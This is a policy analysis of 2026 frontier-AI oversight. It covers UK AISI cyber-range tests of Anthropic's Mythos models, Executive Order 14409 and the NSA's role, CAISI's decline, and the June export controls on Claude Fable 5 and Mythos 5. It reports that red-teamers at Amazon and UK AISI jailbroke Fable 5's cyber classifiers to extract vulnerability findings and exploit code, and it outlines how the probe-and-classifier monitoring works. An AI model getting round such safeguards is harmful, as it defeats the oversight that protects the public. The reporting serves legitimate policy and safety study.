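UK AISI is part of the British government and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses, so its findings could pass directly to other parts of government. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in an emailed response to the May findings, reproduced on longform.social, that cyber capabilities were "advancing much faster than we expected" and were starting to create real risks for organisations with weak defences.

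On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, told firms in a joint statement that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber operations, and work faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. This claim is stronger than UK AISI's range test can support, because the 20-hour figure is an estimate of human effort, not the result of a contest, and the network had no defenders. The authorities may also have relied on other evidence. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) notes that the statement created no new requirements but signalled how the regulator expects firms to apply existing ones.

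According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), Anthropic also agreed, at the request of the Bank of England's governor, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, on weaknesses the model had identified in the global financial system's defences. Utilities joined Glasswing when it expanded in June. Anthropic says it chose them because of the damage an attack could do, and estimates that for most partners an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Its explanation does not mention the range.

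The link between UK AISI's result and the White House is the hardest to establish. In April, Anthropic reported continuing discussions with US officials, and in June it described several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others before the expansion. These statements document contact between the company and the government, but they do not establish that UK AISI's result reached the president's advisers or shaped the later Executive Order 14409.

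### The sceptics and the replies

Several commentators thought the alarm was excessive. Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that a prominent demonstration was easier than a real attack because the testers had turned off sandboxing, the barrier that confines a compromised program. He added that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified conditions, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. The security researcher Schneier wrote in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many smaller models were just as capable. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, considered a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on a well-known cyber benchmark to be solid progress rather than a leap.

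Anthropic's results partly support the objection about sandboxing. Its test on the Firefox browser left out the browser's sandbox, and almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. In a separate external test, the model found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

The claim that progress was merely incremental holds up less well. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. The best models already score close to the maximum on the benchmark that Newport cites, so it cannot show a large difference between them. Epoch AI also thinks that some people found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 because they were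 looking at results for the early version.

The sceptics have a better case when it comes to finding flaws. The firm AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed earlier tools. Reports of serious flaws across 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI notes that spending on the search also rose sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

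In May, Marcus argued that requiring 80% success on METR's software tasks would leave plenty of headroom above Mythos Preview, and that the model was not far off trend on a broader capability index. His point about the index is compatible with Epoch AI's finding, since a model can be near the trend overall and well ahead in one skill. His point about headroom does not apply to UK AISI's cyber tasks, because they already require 80% success and the model met that standard on even the longest ones.

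Two months after the announcement, Anthropic put a version with guardrails on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models widely once it had suitable safeguards, so the later release does not by itself discredit the original caution. But on 2 June the company had written that it did not yet have robust enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. It did restrict Mythos 5, the direct successor, to vetted partners.

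### A tester without a veto

Marcus argues in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that governments should oversee what companies may release, because outsiders cannot separate real concern from advertising. His conclusion does not depend on who was right about the model.

UK AISI does not have that role. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its independence is useful here, and so is its continuity. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that the institute has run the same cyber tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on equal terms. But because the arrangement is voluntary,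 the developer decides whether to give access, when, and to which version.

No British statute requires developers to submit frontier models for testing or lets a regulator stop a release. In the King's Speech of July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do so. The powers it did use apply to potential victims of cyberattacks. Financial supervisors can press a bank to repair its systems faster, but they have no comparable authority over Anthropic. UK AISI's findings could therefore strengthen British cyber defence, but Anthropic still decided who could use the model.

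A British veto would also have had limits. In July the AI Security Institute found that a leading open-weight model trailed the frontier in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Holding back one company's model therefore gives defenders about 4 to 7 months to repair their systems before a model with comparable skills is free to download.

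## Executive Order 14409 and testing by United States agencies

The United States government also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, but it has more influence over the developers than Britain does because most of the leading companies are American. Until the summer of 2026, CAISI, a small civilian body in the Commerce Department, was mainly responsible for this work. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the central judgement to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department.

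### CAISI and its five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI since August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent institute, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

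Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. As in the Boston biology trial, the results therefore provide little information about residual risk. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use attack methods they could not show to a company.

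The agreements have the same weakness as the British ones: a developer can decline to take part. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, adds that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

CAISI has also tested Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found several models from the developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than the American models used for comparison. An official could conclude from this that chip controls are working and should stay, or that the American lead is large enough to allow more sales, so it is hard to say what policy follows. NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" as one purpose of CAISI's agreements, but there seems to be no public evidence that the DeepSeek evaluation decided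 an export licence or a purchasing rule.

The available evidence on chip exports points to other influences. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

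### From a 90-day draft to the signed order

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, officials debated how far the government should go in checking models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early draft would have made the checks mandatory. A later draft gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it. He said he did not want to do anything that could impede the country's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*.

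The order he signed twelve days later allows up to 30 days. Mondaq's legal analysis, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, treats the shorter period as the most significant change, and as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

Security is also an argument for the shorter period. If a review delays outside defenders' access to a model, it uses up part of the 4 to 7 months before open-weight models catch up. A 90-day review would take 43% to 75% of that time, and a 30-day review 14% to 25%.

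### How a model becomes "covered"

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect civilian government networks and is easy to confuse with CAISI. The three agencies must develop a process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

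The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, judging whether a particular model has crossed it, or both. The order does not mention CAISI. The agencies must consult NIST when they design the process, but the order does not list NIST among those the NSA director consults about the determination.

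Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order sets no interval between the release to partners and a public launch. News reports, including the headline of the Tom's Hardware article, often shorten the access period to 30 days before release.

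Anthropic, for example, began wide internal use of Mythos Preview six weeks before it announced partner access. If the framework had existed and Anthropic had offered the model to the government when that use began, the agencies could have had their full 30 days without delaying any partner. The period before a public launch was about two months longer. A developer that goes straight from internal use to a public launch would have less time for government testing.

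Thirty days would be enough for METR's usual software tests and for cyber range tests, since attempts on a range can run in parallel. A trial with human participants like the eight-week one in Boston would not fit, but the order does not call for one.

The threshold is based only on cyber capability. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, or do AI research unaided, would not be a covered frontier model unless it also scored high enough on the cyber benchmark. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift from AI safety to security against attack. Safety was a concern of the Biden administration's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded.

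A clause in section 3 rules out reading that section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws, which became important within days.

### More defence, no brake on development

Most of the order's deadlines concern computer security, and the Congressional Research Service lists when each fell due:

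| Task | Lead | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems and military networks | Committee on National Security Systems; Defense Department | 2 July |
| Issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and help states and infrastructure operators get cyber tools | CISA | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse that finds, checks and helps repair software flaws | Treasury | 2 July |
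| Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July |
| Build the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | 1 August |
| Widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |

The clearinghouse addresses the bottleneck that Anthropic's partners had met that spring in verifying and repairing flaws. The tools that CISA passes on may include covered frontier models, and the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the possible recipients. Biometric Update questions whether such organisations have the staff to run these tools securely. The order also provides no new money, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year.

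CISA acted quickly on some of this, issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June. Under the directive, civilian agencies no longer rely mainly on fixed severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first. CISA linked the directive to how quickly AI now helps people find and exploit flaws.

These measures make sense for almost any plausible test result. Even if UK AISI's range overstated what Mythos Preview could do to a defended network, a hospital would still benefit from better-maintained software. The order cites no evaluation, and its stated purpose refers only to new "national security considerations".

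Of the five levers of national strategy, the order did most for cyber defence and something for access. It added little or no research funding and did not address chips. It also did not restrict the pace of development. It set no limits on training, computing power or internal use, and its opening section promises not to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation. NSPM-11, a memorandum that Trump signed three days later, promotes faster adoption by directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

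### A framework that nobody has published

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. A White House official said that it had met its deadline and that talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The announcement did not include the framework document, the metrics or the date when companies would begin using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News asked about it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and on 13 October.

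Officials have added little since. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos Preview would be covered.

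CAISI stopped publishing its research during the same months, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press' November story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes a struggling agency. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

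Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. CAISI needs both, since it has $10 million and no permanent leader. But it is no longer publishing results that outsiders could compare with those of METR or UK AISI, which makes the critics' fear harder to dismiss.

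### The case against one secret judge, and the case for it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's role. On its reading of the order, the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model never becomes covered, and if it is too low, the agencies spend their 30 days on harmless ones. The NSA also has an interest of its own, because under NSPM-11 the national security agencies are to use the most advanced models.

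In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects mainly to the secrecy. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes on Congress's behalf. Companies will presumably learn their own models' scores, but employees without a security clearance and many of the people who defend critical infrastructure may not see them.

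Hickok also gives the best reason for classifying the benchmark, which is that adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also makes the test harder to spoil, because published problems can end up in the public text that developers use to train models.

These are good arguments for keeping the tasks secret, but not for keeping everything else secret. UK AISI has published how many steps its simulated attack has, how often each model finished and what the test leaves out, apparently without making the test useless. The NSA could also publish a general description of the threshold and the number of models above it. The case for secrecy is even weaker for the rules on choosing trusted partners, since publishing which hospitals or banks qualify would reveal nothing about exploits.

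One argument for giving the job to a security agency is speed. The NSA already has cleared staff and secure facilities, and it can adjust a classified threshold without months of public consultation. By UK AISI's measures, cyber capabilities are growing so fast that a threshold set by statute could be out of date before it took effect. But a wrong threshold can also last longer when few people can challenge it.

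As a middle course, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities, so the extra delay should be manageable. But they depend on federal sponsors, and several already work for the agencies they would check. They could probably catch technical errors, but it is less clear that they would resist political pressure.

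Another risk, according to a warning from the Congressional Research Service, is that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats in one place could become a target for attackers.

### Whether a voluntary scheme works as licensing

In late June the government got OpenAI to limit a model release by asking. OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models for 26 June. Instead, it gave them to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

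The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, considers this episode alongside the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June. It argues that a company that has just seen a rival lose its market will treat the next request as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, calling the executive order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

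The inference about OpenAI's motives is plausible but unproven. OpenAI gave a different reason, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). It said that cooperation was the best way to reach wider access and that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The agencies did not finish the framework until August, so the episode shows how the administration behaved without a framework, not how the framework operates.

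The legal position is also less contradictory than the Center for American Progress suggests. The clause against licensing means only that section 3 creates no such power. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models ten days later, it relied on export controls, which the order had left alone. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully set up mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block it. That is probably right about a formal permit, but a request is different. If a company complies, a judge has nothing to strike down. A company that refuses and sues may spend months in court while its competitors sell.

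The administration has since further blurred the line between voluntary and mandatory measures. In October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that AI companies must report and repair security incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the requirement, which came after Anthropic disclosed some incidents of its own. The task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalty for ignoring it, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

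Critics disagree about what is wrong with this arrangement. Free-market groups worry most that it gives the government leverage over companies. The James Madison Institute warned before the order that if a company needs approval before it can earn revenue, the White House can extract concessions, including over what a model may say. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that the administration could use the government's role in choosing early users against companies it is in conflict with. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, since the Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk and the company had sued. The Center for American Progress raises the hypothetical case of an administration that gives one political party's committee early access before an election but not the other's.

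Other critics object more to the lack of rules than to the intervention. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the approvals were "almost vibes-based", as quoted by PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

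"Licensing" may therefore be too generous a term, because an applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria and appeal against a refusal, and OpenAI had no published criteria to meet in June. GPT-5.6 was delayed by only 12 days, a small fraction of the lead over open-weight models, so RANE's warning that such limits could hand victory to Chinese rivals looks premature. No company is publicly known to have refused a request under the framework, so whether it is really voluntary remains untested.

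### American agencies before British ones

In September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partner countries received the models.

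ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without offering it to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. He also said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The White House's request probably led Anthropic to withhold the model, but this is an inference, because Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

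The order does not mention foreign governments. If an allied institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", the order puts it up to 30 days behind the American agencies. A government can reasonably want to go first, but Britain's defenders would lose time while they wait, and the same models may be on public sale soon afterwards.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped secure the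 access (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

UK AISI had become an important source of public government evidence about American models because CAISI had stopped publishing and the NSA's benchmark was classified. If UK AISI had lost early access for good, the effects would have gone beyond British defence. Other governments and the public would have had to rely more on the developers' own accounts and on evaluators such as METR, whose access the developers control.

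### Prospects for a law after the midterms

Only Congress can decide whether testing stays voluntary. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections, and the new Congress meets in January. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidates.

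The bill most worth following is the FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without him. According to Politico, her version would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one, and would expand safety incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The order's cyber threshold does not cover that risk.

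Other proposals go further. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

Democrats can hold hearings more easily than they can pass laws. A majority party can issue subpoenas by itself, and Democrats have promised many. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Trump delayed even a voluntary order because he feared losing ground to China, so he may well veto a bill that imposes requirements. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Losing Obernolte would make that harder. Such a coalition could start from the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which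 has two Democrats and a Republican as co-chairs.

Democrats also have to agree among themselves on who writes the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

Congress may pass a binding law on chip exports sooner. At the start of December, members of both parties were trying to add new restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. A counter-intelligence scandal at Nvidia prompted much of this support, and as far as the public record shows, no test of a model contributed to it.

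## Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Executive Order 14409 left testing voluntary, but ten days later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used an older law to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had launched the models three days earlier. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

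### Two versions of one model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic says in its system card of 9 June that it built Fable 5 for general use and reserved Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing.

Fable 5 screens for cyberattacks in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, blocked requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building rival frontier models. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber classifiers because its partners need the skills they would block.

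On cyber tasks, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 as long as its classifiers work. In Anthropic's Firefox test, which ran without the browser's sandbox, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The classifiers have to keep Fable 5 users from accessing most of that additional capability.

### What Anthropic concluded before the launch

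Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached it. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

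Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two statements are compatible, because a model can speed up a team of experts without being able to replace them. Whether a model crosses a threshold therefore depends heavily on where the company sets it.

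The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise on a harmless proxy task, protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the plans, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

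With only six pairs, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance if the two groups were equally good. Even a tie would be notable, since specialists would be expected to win, but such a small exercise could easily miss an advantage that specialists still had. Nobody did the task without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate.

However, reviewers found that Mythos 5 was weak at original ideas and tended to carry out plans even after detecting flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work. It concluded that the risk from novel weapons was low but higher than for any earlier model, and that a sophisticated state might have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, such as by stealing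 the weights.

UK AISI found Mythos 5 about as capable of cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. Both models completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts. Neither finished a new range with basic defences such as anti-virus software, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but added the new classifiers before general release.

### How well the safeguards held

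A week before the launch, Anthropic still considered its safeguards too weak for a wide release, but in its own tests the new safeguards were much stronger. An automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of harmful cyber tasks, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards produced two successful jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards), each of which worked on only one task. But the contestants had no API access and could not run highly automated attacks.

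UK AISI got further, developing a jailbreak within a few hours that drew answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, its testers extended the jailbreak to tasks with several steps, though it worked only some of the time and could not reliably complete a long attack. These results were interim, and the institute cautioned against comparing models by how long they took to jailbreak. It was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5.

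Anyone who read the system card on launch day could therefore learn that skilled testers had partly broken the safeguards. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of attack by top experts, but it did not claim they were unbreakable and relied on monitoring to catch attacks that succeeded.

### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give details of the national security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

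The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, perhaps within weeks. RANE (2026) identifies the other company as Amazon and reports that its findings raised White House concern about Chinese access.

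*In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, The Executive Brief's second-hand summary of press reporting, gives a fuller account. In that account, officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA, felt they had "proof", and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but made no commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", and the controls followed soon after.

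Anthropic disputes the importance of the finding more than the facts. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, prompting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company argued that if everyone had to recall products over jailbreaks this narrow, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

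### An export without a shipment

The letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick invoked a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. The stated reason was an "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence, according to The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*.

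Such letters usually restrict dealings with particular foreign parties. Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States. It even applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a customer's software could also cause a breach if it automatically passed a foreign colleague's request to one of the models.

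Lawyers disagree about whether the department had this power. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case that it did, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model, like many controlled items, has both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

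The main objection to the controls is that nothing left the country. Anthropic kept the weights on its servers, and users sent questions and received answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats it as unsettled whether such an exchange counts as an export. Specialists quoted in a Reuters report in the Miami Herald said the regulations do not control remote access. Anthropic complied with the order and apparently never challenged it in court, so no judge has ruled on the question.

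The order's scope also doesn't match its stated ground well. Most foreign users have nothing to do with military intelligence. The government could reply that online services have little information about their customers, so an intelligence officer could sign up under any name. But the order didn't cover an American criminal with the same jailbreak, who lost access only because Anthropic cut off everyone.

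Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The reported check by the NSA suggests that other agencies may still have been involved, but no formal process required their agreement.

### What changed before the controls ended

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick had decided appropriate safeguards were in place. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered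 more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, which makes sense if officials trusted the approved organisations more than they trusted the classifiers.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often.

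Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI has not published those tests. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure reportedly prompted the order.

The company also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff, computing power and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests. Meanwhile, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and members of Congress had questioned the new use of export law in a letter of 18 June.

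Any of these could have ended the controls, but the public record does not show which did. Bloomberg, not the government, published Lutnick's letter of 12 June. There appears to be no public copy of Amazon's report, no account from the NSA of what it checked, and no list of conditions Anthropic had to meet. Nor has anyone shown that the government finished protecting its own systems, the reason an official had given for keeping the model restricted.

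### The separate quarrel with the Pentagon

Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Bove traces this to the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That dispute was about terms of use, and he mentions no test results. The designation also came from a different department than the export controls, and it restricted the government's own use of Anthropic's products rather than use by foreigners.

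The two disputes overlapped. On 23 June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some staff at the NSA, which helps assess the dangers of such models, could no longer use Mythos 5. The reasons were apparently unrelated to the model's safety.

There is little evidence that the quarrel made the Commerce Department harsher. The administration also sought limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though no similar dispute with that company is known. OpenAI agreed to a non-binding request, while Anthropic had reportedly declined an informal request before it received a binding order. A general concern about powerful cyber models explains both cases reasonably well, though bad relations may still have made a compromise with Anthropic harder to reach.

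### Whether a safety finding drove the decision

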